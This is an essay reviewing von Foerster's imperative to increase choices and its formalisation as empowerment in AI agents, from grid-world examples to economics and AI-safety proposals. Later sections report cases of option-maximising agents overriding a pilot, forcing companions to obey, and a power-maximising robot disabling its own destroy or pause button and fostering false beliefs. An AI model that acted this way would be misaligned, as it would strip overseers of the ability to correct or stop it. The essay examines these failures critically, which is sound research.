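The designers still had to choose which variables the agent's empowerment would cover. In Crafter they measured it only over the things the agent carries. Otherwise it would have included fine control over the agent's own health and hunger, including the ability to make itself less healthy. In another test, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. The ant went to the middle of the arena when empowerment covered all 42 variables, but went to the ball when it covered only the ball's position.

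### Do more options make an agent more resilient?

Hornischer, Plakolb, Jäger and Füllsack argue that the central cells of a grid, which have the most reachable states, are also the most resilient if the grid shifts. For example, the ten-by-ten board might slide one cell in a random direction while the agent stays in place, and the agent is lost if it is no longer on the board. Two of the four possible slides are fatal to an agent in a corner, and one is fatal to an agent elsewhere on an edge. An agent in one of the four central cells survives any slide of up to four cells.

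This argument is attractive because keeping its options open protects the agent against slides even if its model doesn't include them. If that were true in general, it would be a strong reason to follow von Foerster's rule, since people's models leave out a great deal.

It works on the board because the number of reachable cells and the danger from a slide both depend on how far away the walls are. In other cases they depend on different things. With a long horizon, an agent can reach the most cells from the doorway between two rooms. But if the dividing wall slides sideways by one cell, an agent in the doorway ends up inside the wall, while an agent in the middle of either room is unharmed.

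Options can also share a weakness. The nine end states that follow the training course might all require the same certificate. If there is a one-in-five chance that employers will stop recognising it, there is a one-in-five chance of losing all nine. If four jobs each have an independent one-in-five chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all four is only one in 625. Someone worried about surprises should therefore prefer the four jobs, even though counting options favours the nine end states.

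In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a related result about changes in what the agent wants. The agent first learns a set of skills without knowing what they will be for. Each state then receives a random reward, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most on average. If *J* is the average reward it can expect and *I* is the information that its choice of skill carries into its future state, then

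*J* ≥ *I* / (*c*√(2π)), where *c* ≈ 0.8

If *I* is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the expected reward is at least about half of *I*. Empowerment is the largest *I* available from a given state, so a highly empowered agent with the right skills is guaranteed to adapt fairly well.

The guarantee has three important limits, which Ji and colleagues also set out:

- It is only a minimum. An agent that can reliably reach either of two end states may have more empowerment than one that can reach three less reliably, and still adapt less well.
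- It assumes that the rewards favour no state over another. If everything worth having depends on something the agent cannot control, it can have enormous empowerment and gain almost nothing from it.
- It applies to a finite list of states. In a continuous space, an agent might be able to put a cup in any of a million distinguishable positions within a millimetre of each other. That is a great deal of empowerment, but if nearby positions have nearly the same value, it hardly matters which one the agent picks.

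The theorem also assumes that the world still works as it did when the agent learned its skills, so it does not support the argument about a shifting grid. That argument needs separate evidence about which disturbances are likely. An agent with that evidence could include the disturbances in its model and prepare for them directly.

### Freedom inside a model

Dodig-Crnkovic objects that freedom inside a model does not guarantee a good answer to the problem modelled, and the agent at the locked door is a clear example. The objection applies to any advice based on a model, including advice on how to reach a goal, so it is a reason to test the model rather than to reject option counting in particular.

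However, FSX gives an agent less occasion to do that than most methods do. If the agent had a goal behind the door, it would try to go through, fail, and learn that the door was locked. An FSX agent can value an option without ever using it, so it can stay wrong about whether the option exists. Von Foerster's aesthetical imperative, "If you desire to see, learn how to act", applies here. A reward for improving predictions, like the one Mantiuk and colleagues added, would probably get the agent to try the handle.

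An agent may get better at predicting the wrong things, and some states may be missing from every model it could use. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary empowerment treats the agent's way of describing the world as fixed. They propose a second measure, representational empowerment, which is high when an agent can reliably reach many different models by editing the one it has. In practice, they judge an edit by which goals the agent can achieve with the new model.

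They compared this measure with human behaviour in an experiment with 70 people, who had to discover how the properties of some flasks affected one another. Before each test, participants chose whether to observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and moved towards medium over successive tasks. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than ordinary empowerment did, while ordinary empowerment better predicted which flask and property people chose to change. Those who used medium detail more often also achieved more of their goals, though the correlation was weak (0.24) and does not show that the level of detail was the cause.

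## From "increase" to "maximise", and the cost of never committing

Von Foerster's verb is "increase", but an FSX agent maximises. An agent leaving a corner of the ten-by-ten board does both, since every move inward raises the number of reachable cells. But with a horizon of two steps, that number never exceeds 13. An agent that has reached 13 cannot obey the ethical imperative as von Foerster worded it, but it can still maximise by staying among the cells that score 13.

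Any model with a finite list of states has a ceiling like this, so an agent that must increase its count at every step eventually runs out of permitted moves.

Von Foerster's softer wording, "I always try to act", helps only someone who doesn't know that they already have as many options as possible, since people can hardly try to do what they know is impossible. Another possible fix is to read "increase" as "have more options than you otherwise would". Suppose someone in a burning building has ten ways out, and in a minute will have four if they do nothing and seven if they shut a door. On this reading, shutting the door is an increase, although seven is fewer than ten. But in the middle of the board, doing nothing already keeps the number of options at its maximum, so the agent still has no permitted move.

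### Four decision rules

A formaliser could replace "always increase" with "maximise", with "never decrease", or with "keep the count at or above some level". The corridor of five squares, where the two-step counts are three, four and five from squares 1, 2 and 3, is enough to tell these rules apart. If the level to keep is four, the rules permit the following moves:

| | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 |
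|---|---|---|---|
| Always increase | Right | Right | None |
| Maximise | Right | Right | Stay |
| Never decrease | Stay or right | Stay or right | Stay |
| Keep at least four | Right | Stay or right | Left, stay or right |

"Always increase" and "maximise" differ only on square 3 here, but on the board they also differ elsewhere. An agent against the bottom wall, one cell along from the corner, has a count of 8. It can raise this to 9 by moving further along the wall or to 11 by moving up. Either move satisfies "always increase", but a maximiser has to move up. Von Foerster's "increase" is therefore more lenient than FSX while some move can still raise the count, and impossible to obey once none can.

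"Never decrease" lets the agent stay forever on square 1, which has the worst count in the corridor, but forbids it to leave square 3 once it is there. Only the threshold lets an agent on square 3 move for its own reasons. This seems closest to how sensible people treat their options, who keep enough of them and pursue other goals. But someone has to choose the threshold. A threshold of three allows every move in the corridor, and a threshold of five stops an agent on square 3 from moving at all.

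### A ticket for five cities

An agent stands on a station platform with a ticket for a single journey to any one of five cities. It can reach all five destinations until it boards a train, and then only one. A maximiser therefore waits. At each new time step it builds a new tree, finds the same five destinations and waits again. It never uses the ticket, even though the ticket is valuable to it only because it could be used.

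"Never decrease" has the same result, and "always increase" permits neither waiting nor boarding. A threshold of one destination allows the agent to board, but also to wait for ever.

Looking further ahead can make the problem worse. Suppose each city has ten places to visit, all one step from its station, and every train journey takes one step. With a horizon of one, the agent counts 6 reachable states from the platform (the platform and five stations) and 11 from any city, so it boards. With a horizon of two, it counts 56 from the platform, because all fifty places are now within reach, but still only 11 from a city, so it waits. Anything reachable from a city is reachable from the platform in one more step, so an agent that looks far enough ahead loses nothing by waiting, provided the trains keep running.

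If the trains stop running, a maximiser does eventually travel. Say the last trains to the five cities leave at six, seven, eight, nine and ten o'clock. At six, boarding would leave the agent one destination, while waiting leaves four. The agent keeps waiting until ten, when waiting any longer would leave it no destination, so it boards the ten o'clock train and goes to whichever city the timetable put last.

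Discounting doesn't make the agent board either. With a discount factor *γ*, five options at every step add up to 5/(1 − *γ*) and one option at every step adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*), so waiting is worth five times as much as boarding whatever *γ* is. A discount can make an agent prefer earlier options to later ones, but it gives the agent no reason to use any of them.

A task reward can get the agent to travel if it is large enough. If the programmer adds a reward for arriving to the count of options, that reward must exceed the four options the agent gives up by travelling. With a ticket for twenty cities, it must exceed nineteen, so a ticket that covers more cities requires a larger reward. If options are measured in bits, the required reward grows more slowly (it must exceed 2.3 bits for five cities and 4.3 for twenty), but it still grows. A reward for arriving is also a goal, and FSX was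 supposed to work without one.

The remaining fix is to value the path the agent actually takes, as the maximum occupancy principle does, instead of the options it holds. An agent that counts the cities it has visited will board at once. But if its ticket allows unlimited travel, it won't settle in any city until it has seen all five. A person who lived like that would still not have committed to anything.

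### Saving and never spending

The same problem came up in 2022 in a forum debate about AI. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need to learn in detail what people value, as long as it tries to empower them. Nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that supplies these will be useful to people whatever their goals.

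Charlie Steiner replied that such a helper would not care about the things he wanted power for. It would even oppose his pursuing them, "because I might spend my power on them". By its measure, the best outcome would be to persuade or alter him until he wanted power for its own sake. Steiner compared this to rivers all running into one ocean, because people would end up wanting the same thing whatever they wanted at the start. Another commenter agreed that the helper would want people to accumulate resources rather than spend them.

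Another critic gave examples of people who deliberately give up control for a while, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. The critic argued that people need to be able to commit to a decision, even when this reduces their empowerment. JenniferRM pointed out that a helper that maximises people's empowerment would resist even a slight reduction, since it prefers the highest level to any lower one.

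Cannell concedes that a long-term view favours saving over spending. He suggests tuning the helper's discount rate to match a human one, but would prefer the helper to learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title includes "almost". He also argues that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when a submarine trip yields knowledge and a good story to tell. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten at home alone is an exception.

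The discount rate fails for the same reason it did on the platform. With it, the helper might let someone cash in a pension early, but would then favour keeping the cash over spending it. The point about conversion is fair up to a point, but it means that a dinner with friends is justified only by the influence it brings. Learned values would solve the problem, but the proposal was meant to make them unnecessary, at least for the long term.

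Cannell's main argument is the mathematical claim that, as the discount factor approaches 1, plans that maximise power converge with plans that maximise whatever the person really values. This is partly right. Suppose someone has £1,000 earning 5% a year, expects to live another forty years, doesn't discount the future, and wants only to give one enormous party. They should save for forty years and then spend £7,040. An option-maximising helper would give them the same advice until the day of the party, and then advise them to cancel it. The two plans differ only on that day, but the party was the whole reason for saving. If the person could live for ever, they would always have a reason to put the party off for another year, so even they would never hold it.

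The critics could also point to an experiment, cited in the debate, in which a program helped people land a simulated spacecraft. Its training combined the game's reward with a term for the pilot's empowerment. When that term had too much weight, the program tended to override the pilot and hover. Cannell answers that the program did help people land with other settings, and that the game is too short to be a fair test. With limited fuel and years of life ahead, a pilot would keep more options by landing. That is probably true, but the pilot would then be landing because the fuel is limited, much as the traveller took the ten o'clock train because of the timetable.

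One commenter in the same debate said they wanted to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. That wish isn't a failure to plan for the long term, since most people would be better off without that option.

### Dworkin's case against more options

The usual argument that more options can't hurt is short. If *u*(*x*) is the value of option *x*, and a person will pick the best one available, then a set *A* is worth

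*V*(*A*) = max *u*(*x*), for *x* in *A*

Adding an option can raise this maximum or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In *More Choice Is Always Better*, Blinder (2017) remarks that everyone knows the title's claim is wrong in everyday life, but that economists' "union card" forbids them from believing so at work.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin set out to refute it in a 1982 article, reprinted as a chapter, *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). One of his arguments is that deciding takes time and effort. Suppose each option has a random value between 0 and 1, and the effort of examining one subtracts 0.01. Someone who has to examine all *n* options can expect the best to be worth *n*/(*n* + 1), minus 0.01*n* for the effort. This net value is highest with nine options, at 0.81, and falls to zero with ninety-nine. If they can stop after nine, the other ninety do no harm. *When More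 Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* finds a finite best number in a more realistic model of shopping, in which consumers facing too many alternatives may give up and choose nothing.

How often this happens is unclear. In 2010, the psychologist Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues pooled 50 studies of "choice overload" and found an average effect of about zero, with some studies showing harm and others a benefit.

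Dworkin also argues that options bring responsibility. If people could have prevented something, others can blame them for letting it happen. This is a real burden, but von Foerster would hardly have counted it as an objection, since he complained in Paris that people avoid responsibility.

Harm caused by other people's reactions is harder to dismiss. In *Against the Right to Die*, David Velleman builds on Dworkin's article to argue that some options harm even people who always choose well. If a night cashier can open the safe, robbers have a reason to threaten him. He is right to open it at gunpoint, but he would have been better off unable to. Similarly, a legal right to duel gives a man a reason to fight, because refusing a challenge would damage his reputation. He would lose nothing by not fighting if nobody could duel.

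Velleman adds that gaining an option can remove an outcome that existed only by default. Someone invited to dinner can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent without having declined. People may also infer something about themselves from an offer. A student offered extra lessons may conclude that the teacher thinks they are falling behind, lose confidence, and end up needing the lessons.

Adding an option not to choose doesn't always save the principle. People can ask a doctor to decide for them, and that may well be an improvement, but the same approach doesn't work for the invitation. As Velleman observes, asking people whether they would like to be invited puts them in much the same awkward position as inviting them.

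Dworkin applied a similar point to John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives everyone the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Rawls defended this by saying that nobody has to use a liberty they don't want. According to Green's (2012) lecture notes, *Dworkin on choice Notes for November 14*, Dworkin replied that everyone else gets the liberty too, so a person can reasonably object to it even if they never use it. For example, someone who would never pollute a river may still not want others to be free to pollute it.

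Because von Foerster's rule contains the word "always", particular situations like Dworkin's are enough to refute it. They don't prove that people would lead better lives with fewer options overall, and someone could accept all of Dworkin's cases and still think that most societies offer too little choice.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling found the most useful cases of this kind in negotiation. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quotes his earlier observation that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

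Suppose a company asks a union to accept a pay cut. The company would like 10% but would accept 5% to avoid a strike, and it knows that the union's leader would rather concede 10% than strike. If the leader has authority to concede up to 10%, the company holds out for 10% and gets it. If the members have forbidden any cut above 5%, the company settles for 5%, provided it knows about the restriction. The leader has fewer options in the second case but gets a better deal.

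A simple FSX agent would miss this. A negotiator with a world model like that of the flocking agents would assume that the company's demand stays the same whatever the leader can concede, so the extra authority would look like a gain with no drawback.

People also bind themselves against their own later decisions. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, begins with the passage in Homer where Ulysses learns that he can hear the Sirens and live if his crew ties him to the ship. Even a perfect model of the Sirens would not lead an FSX agent to choose the rope, because its tree contains everything the agent *could* do, not just what it *will* do. Untied, Ulysses could still sail past, so the untied branch contains every future in the tied branch and others. By that count the rope can only remove options, but Ulysses wants it because he expects to choose badly.

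Even so, Ulysses had reason to want rope on board. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) models a person who expects to feel temptation but isn't yet sure what the best course will be. Such a person prefers to be able to commit later, once things are clearer. An agent that counts the power to bind itself as an option can therefore follow von Foerster's rule by keeping that power available, though not by using it.

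### Kreps and preference for flexibility

The best formal case in favour of more options comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Kreps considers a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. The person regards every menu as at least as good as any part of it. They may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which makes no sense if a menu is worth only as much as its best item. Kreps showed that the person then behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. With *s* standing for a possible future taste and *p*(*s*) for its probability, the value of a menu is

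*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s*) max *u*(*x*, *s*), for *x* in *A*

For each taste, one finds the best item on the menu, and then takes the average. (Kreps's own formula has no separate probabilities, because a person's ranking of menus can't reveal whether a taste is likely or merely strong.)

Suppose someone is equally likely to keep enjoying driving or to come to hate it. A car is worth 10 to them if they still enjoy driving and 2 if they hate it, while a train is worth 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. Either one alone is worth 6 on average. Having both is worth 9 on average, because they can take the car if they still enjoy driving and the train if they don't.

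Plain counting is a special case. If there are *n* equally likely tastes, and each makes a different option worth 1 and all the others worth 0, a menu of *k* options is worth *k*/*n*. The count is therefore a reasonable measure for someone with no idea which option they will want. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) defends counting differently. It starts from the principle that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, which isn't enough to compare most pairs of menus. Among the rankings that do compare every pair, ranking by number of items implies choices that are closest to that principle when all cases are taken together.

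Kreps's person can decide when to use the train ticket. Suppose that one of the five cities will turn out to be worth 10 and the others nothing. If the traveller will learn which is which before the trains leave, the five-city ticket is worth 10, compared with 2 for a ticket to a single city picked now. Once a friend has rung from the right city, the option of going to the other four is worth nothing. If no news will ever come, the traveller can only guess, and the five-city ticket is worth no more than the single one. Flexibility therefore has value only while there is something left to learn, and a traveller who understands this waits for the news and boards as soon as it comes.

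In the model, a larger menu is never worse, so it can't represent the cashier or Ulysses. Economists have since relaxed that assumption. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) keeps only a weaker principle, that adding an option does no harm if the menu already does better than the option in every possible state of the world. An option that isn't inferior in this way may make the menu better or worse. This allows for the Sirens, whose song tempts because it isn't obviously inferior at the time. The weaker principle still doesn't fit the extra lessons, which may hurt a good student who has no use for them.

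### A means or an end

For Kreps's traveller, options help in coping with uncertainty and lose their value once the uncertainty is gone. On that view, von Foerster should have written "sometimes" or "until you know what you want" instead of "always". His rule would be sound practical advice about preparing for the unknown, with exceptions like any other.

But it doesn't fit what von Foerster said in Paris. When the friend rings, the traveller's question becomes decidable, because their tastes and the news together determine the answer. Von Foerster was concerned with questions that no such call will settle. If nothing makes one city the right one, Kreps's formula gives no reason to prefer five destinations to one, yet by von Foerster's account only this traveller really decides anything. The ethical imperative therefore seems to require valuing options as an end, or at least as something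 a person must have to decide at all.

Valuing options in that way doesn't have to mean accumulating them. Velleman argues that respecting a person's capacity to decide doesn't require trying to maximise their options. Someone who cares about deciding also has to decide sometimes, which closes off options.

One version of the rule would be consistent with this. The traveller could compare only the five trains, without counting waiting as an option, and take the one to the city that would leave the most options open. Von Foerster's advice would then help the traveller choose a train, but not decide whether to board one, and the traveller would board without a reward for any particular city. But the traveller would still need some other way to decide when to leave, because ranking the trains gives no reason to leave today rather than tomorrow.

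## Whose options are counted

An FSX agent counts only the states that it can reach itself and treats other agents as moving parts of its surroundings. Von Foerster's imperative doesn't specify whose choices should increase, but it seems to include other people's. An ethical rule that covered only the speaker's own choices would be odd, and in the lecture he arrives at the imperative straight after an argument about other people.

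### The argument against solipsism

The gentleman in the bowler hat is a solipsist, someone who believes that he alone is real. Von Foerster allows that a single organism could hold this view consistently, and objects only once there are two. He compares them to the inhabitants of Earth and Venus, who can each believe that they live at the centre of the universe until they meet. They then need a third point of reference, which astronomers found in the sun. In "Reality = Community", that reference is the relation between two people. Someone can reject the principle of relativity behind this argument without making a logical mistake, but then, von Foerster writes, "my language is monologue, and my logic mono-logic".

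This establishes at most that other people exist and decide things for themselves, not that I should leave them things to decide. A chess player assumes that the opponent is a real person with plans, and plays better as a result, but still aims to leave the opponent in check with no legal move.

A more ambitious reading applies the argument to value. Suppose I claim that only my options matter, and you claim that only yours do. Each claim is consistent on its own, but they can't both be true, so von Foerster's principle of relativity rejects them. G. E. Moore made a similar argument against egoism in 1903. The usual reply is that an egoist doesn't need to claim that only their own options matter. If the rule is that each person should increase their own options, we can both follow it without contradiction, just as two chess players can both try to win. Our interests may conflict, but the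 principle rules out only contradictions.

Von Foerster might not have minded this gap. He leaves everyone free to adopt or reject the principle, so by his own standards, whether to care about other people's options seems to be an undecidable question. But anyone who formalises the principle has to write an answer into the program.

### Self and other in one model

In their 2020 article, Hornischer, Plakolb, Jäger and Füllsack try to derive concern for others from this argument by treating "self" and "other" as parts of one model. The idea has some appeal for a constructivist, because if my brain computes the world I live in, it computes both the self and the other in that world, and neither obviously takes priority.

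An agent can include other people in its world model without counting their options. Charlesworth and Turner's flocking agents, for example, model both themselves and their neighbours but count only their own future views.

Suppose instead that a state records both where I am and where you are. If I can reach 8 places and you can independently reach 4, together we can reach 8 × 4 = 32 joint states. Locking you in one place would cut the number to 8. An agent that tries to maximise this number therefore has a reason to leave you free, which seems to be what the argument needed.

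Unfortunately, the count is the same if I control you completely. If you go wherever I send you, there are still 8 places for me and 4 for you, which makes 32 joint states. The count is also the same if I replace you with a loose wheel that can stop in any of four positions. This measure counts the variety you add to the world, whether or not you decide anything.

Empowerment makes the problem worse because it counts only what my actions determine. If you move freely, your movements are noise and I have log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If you obey me, I can bring about any of the 32 joint states, so I have 5 bits and you have none. An agent that maximised its own empowerment over the joint state would therefore have a reason to make its companions obey it.

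To avoid this, an agent has to estimate what you could bring about by your own actions and value that for its own sake. Researchers have built machines that do this, but they had to add it as a separate assumption because it doesn't follow from putting two people in one model.

### Taking a rival's options

Without that assumption, an FSX agent will cut someone else's options whenever this gives it more of its own. For example, suppose two agents are in the corridor of five squares and can neither pass each other nor share a square. Agent A is on square 3, agent B is on square 5, and A moves next. Both look far enough ahead to count every square that the other isn't blocking. If A stays put, it expects B to step to square 4, which would leave A with three squares and B with two. If A steps to square 4 first, A has four squares and B has one. A therefore steps forward, and B can't move until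 A retreats. The two agents have five squares between them in either case, so A's extra square comes from B.

A does this without any hostility. In *New and Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Julian Togelius made the hostility explicit by creating dungeon-game opponents that minimise the player's empowerment. With the same policy, the opponents found new ways to make trouble when the designers changed the level, the rules or the opponents' abilities. Guckelsberger and Salge had earlier made friendly companions by maximising the player's empowerment, so the same formula can produce a friend or an enemy depending on whether it is maximised or minimised, whereas FSX has no term for the player.

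Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open. So an agent with an ordinary goal may also have a reason to take square 4, even if nobody designed it to count squares.

### Adding up two people's options

Suppose a formaliser decides to count everyone's options. The counts then have to become a single ranking. Two people have 8 and 2 options, and a choice between two policies would change these numbers as follows:

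| | First person | Second person | Sum | Sum of base-2 logarithms | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4.00 | 2 |
| Policy P | 16 | 1 | 17 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Policy Q | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4.58 | 4 |

"The number of choices" most naturally suggests the sum, which is higher for P by 17 to 10, even though P leaves the second person with nothing to decide. Q comes out ahead if we add the logarithms instead, or if we count only the worse-off person's options. The measures also differ on what counts as an increase. Q leaves the sum at its present level, because the second person gains only as many options as the first loses. P leaves the total of the logarithms unchanged, because doubling one person's options exactly makes up for halving the other's.

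Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the counts, so it agrees with the count of joint states. It protects the second person only up to a point. If P gave the first person 25 options instead of 16, P would rank higher by this measure too, because 25 × 1 is more than 6 × 4. Ranking by the smaller count avoids this problem, but it ignores any gain to the person with more options. It ranks a world where both people have 3 options above one where the first has a million and the second has 2.

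All three measures also count the same option more than once if several people can reach it but only one can take it, like the free seat on the train.

### Helping without guessing

Most machines built to increase somebody else's options serve one person, which avoids the problem of adding up different people's options. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead of guessing the person's goal. Guessing goes wrong when several goals fit the person's behaviour equally well, or when the real goal isn't among those the assistant considers. In simulations of such cases, the empowering assistant avoided mistakes that a goal-guessing one made. The method also helped people land a simulated spacecraft in the experiment discussed in the debate about Cannell's proposal.

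Empowerment was too slow to calculate during training, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. Their program simulates the person acting at random and measures the variance of their final positions. In a predictable world, this variance is a reasonable guide to how much the person can do. But where chance plays a large part, it would also include outcomes the person doesn't control, so the room whose buttons have random effects would score higher.

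Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take on whole populations. Their robot has no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. For each person and each goal on a long list, it estimates how likely the person would be to attain the goal if they pursued it. A goal is a set of outcomes, such as all those in which the person is in the garden. If *V*(*g*) is the probability of attaining goal *g*, the person's power in bits is

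*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

Someone who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits. An exponent *ζ* above 1 gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham set *ζ* to 2.

This measure separates the two rooms more sharply than empowerment does. In room 2, where each button reliably leads to its own state, a person has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. In room 1, they reach each of eight states with a probability of 1/8, whichever one they aim for, which gives log₂ (8 × 1/64) = −3 bits. A single certain outcome scores zero, so having the outcome decided by chance scores lower than having no alternative.

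The preference for reliability can also lead the robot to remove a choice. Suppose someone can try for A or B, and gets the one they want 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. With *ζ* = 2, their power is log₂ (2 × 0.7²), which is slightly below zero. If the robot arranges for them to get A whatever they do, their power is exactly zero, so the robot has a reason to take the decision away from them. It has this reason whenever attempts succeed less than about 71% of the time. A helper that maximised their empowerment would leave the decision with them, because their empowerment is 0.12 bits with the choice and zero without it. Taking the decision away is hard to reconcile with a rule about increasing the number of choices, although many people would accept it when the stakes are high and A is the better outcome.

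### The robot's picture of people

To estimate *V*(*g*), the robot needs a model of how people behave. In the 2025 paper's model, people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, which makes them more likely to take a good action than a bad one. They have fixed expectations about one another, which may come from social norms and may be mistaken. They also expect the robot to do the worst thing that its public commitments still allow. Heitzig and Potham don't consider this last assumption realistic, but they include it because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, for example by labelling its buttons and then following the labels.

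The list of goals must be wide enough that every possible outcome fulfils at least one. The robot also needs a world model good enough to plan with, and errors in that model affect more than the robot's own options. Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate picture of people.

### Protecting the last alternative

To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham add up a penalty for each person, which shrinks as that person's power grows:

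*U* = −(Σ 2^(−*ξW*))^*η*

They set *ξ* to 1. If all outcomes are certain, each person's penalty is then 1 divided by their number of options. The exponent *η*, which is 1.1 in their simulation, discourages large swings in power over time and doesn't affect the ranking of single situations. For the people with 8 and 2 options, the penalties add up to 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.63. Policy Q lowers the total to 1/6 + 1/4 = 0.42, and policy P raises it to 1/16 + 1 = 1.06. The total under P would stay above 1 however many options the first person gained, so no gain to the first person can make up for taking the second person's last alternative.

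The formula does allow trades between people who have many options. If someone with 100 options loses one, another person with 100 gaining two would make up for it, as would someone with 200 gaining five.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of people grows. Suppose three people have two options each, for a total penalty of 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two five each, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026) give the general condition in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If *k* other people start with two options each, no gains to them can outweigh the loss of one person's last alternative as long as *k* ≤ 2^*ξ* − 1. With *ξ* = 1, this covers only one other person. Covering a thousand others would require a *ξ* of about 10, and covering eight billion would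 require about 33. At such values, the total depends almost entirely on the people who are worst off.

Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal individual rights. In a large population, though, setting *ξ* to 1 doesn't make the aversion nearly strong enough to secure such a right.

The 2026 paper derives most of these formulas from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived counting. According to one axiom, adding an infinitely powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged. Together with the axiom that more power for anyone is an improvement, this implies that adding anyone with finite power makes the total worse. A new person with eight options adds 1/8 to the penalty. If the dead dropped out of the sum, the death of the person with two options would reduce the total penalty from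 0.63 to 0.13. This problem doesn't arise in Heitzig and Potham's models, where the set of people is fixed, but they expect difficulties in larger settings with population ethics and with who counts as human.

### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out what their objective implies in several small cases, including how many options an assistant should offer. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, but theirs stops at about (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With *β* = 2 and *ζ* = 2, the best number is six, and the person gets what they want about 60% of the time. With a hundred options, they would get it about 7% of the time. Their objective therefore reflects something like Dworkin's point that choosing is difficult, which simply counting options would leave out.

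The robot also checks orders before acting on them. Suppose a person who wants one of two things orders the wrong one 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of getting the right one by 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the order is worth 0.89 to the person. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the two answers differ, the order is worth 0.96. A second confirmation would lower the value slightly because of the extra delay. The robot does eventually obey, because a person could attain nothing by giving orders it never carried out. This partly answers the complaint that an empowering helper would only ever let people save.

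The robot's treatment of its own off switches is more troubling. If it can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it, it will usually leave the pause button working, because a pause deprives people of its help only for a while. It will usually disable the destroy button, and according to the 2025 paper, it leaves that button working only if it expects that people are very unlikely to press it. If the robot rates its own help very highly, it may disable the pause button as well.

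Heitzig and Potham reply that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But this reply relies on the formula, which is itself in doubt. If the world model overrates the robot's usefulness, people who notice the error can no longer act on it.

The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another. If people cooperate only because each expects the others to, the robot has a reason to encourage that expectation even when it is wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. The robot could also become more powerful than the people it serves, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. The objective has no term for the robot's own power, so it does not directly prevent this.

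The simulation in the 2025 paper tests very little of this. It has one robot and one person, with a locked door between the person and the place they want to reach. The robot has no information about that goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That is a good result, since nobody rewarded it for any of these steps. But a robot that counted the cells the person could reach would have had the same reason to open the door, and a simulation with only one person can't test aggregation across people.

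### Influence without results

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares this kind of measure with empowerment and proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can make a very poor choice for the person it serves. Suppose someone who might want tea, coffee, soup or water uses a drinks machine with a working button for each. They have 2 bits of empowerment. Replacing the buttons with a dial that sets the display to any of 1,000 colours would raise this to about 10 bits, so an assistant maximising their empowerment would install the dial even if the machine then poured only water.

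Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a third quantity, goal revelation, which lies between attaining goals and having influence. It measures how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. It can't exceed empowerment, and it must be high if the person would reliably attain whichever goal they had. But high revelation doesn't show that anyone gets what they want. If someone rewires the drinks machine so that the tea button pours coffee, the coffee button pours soup, and so on, every customer gets the wrong drink, but an observer who knows the wiring can still tell what each one wanted.

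Attaining goals therefore guarantees the other two, but not the reverse. In simulated random environments that ruled out both these failures, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

This is a good argument for measuring the goals people can attain instead of the influence they have. But someone must then list the goals, which again raises the problem of what counts as one option. If the list treats tea at forty temperatures as forty goals, owning a kettle with a thermostat greatly increases a person's measured power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself, and they mention further work on how the choice of goals can be gamed when attainment is the objective.

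### An assistant that knows when to stop

A language model helping someone write cannot list every possible future state. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable substitute for assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. If the next few lines are easy to predict, the programmer gains little influence over the result by writing them, so the assistant should write them and stop when there is something to decide.

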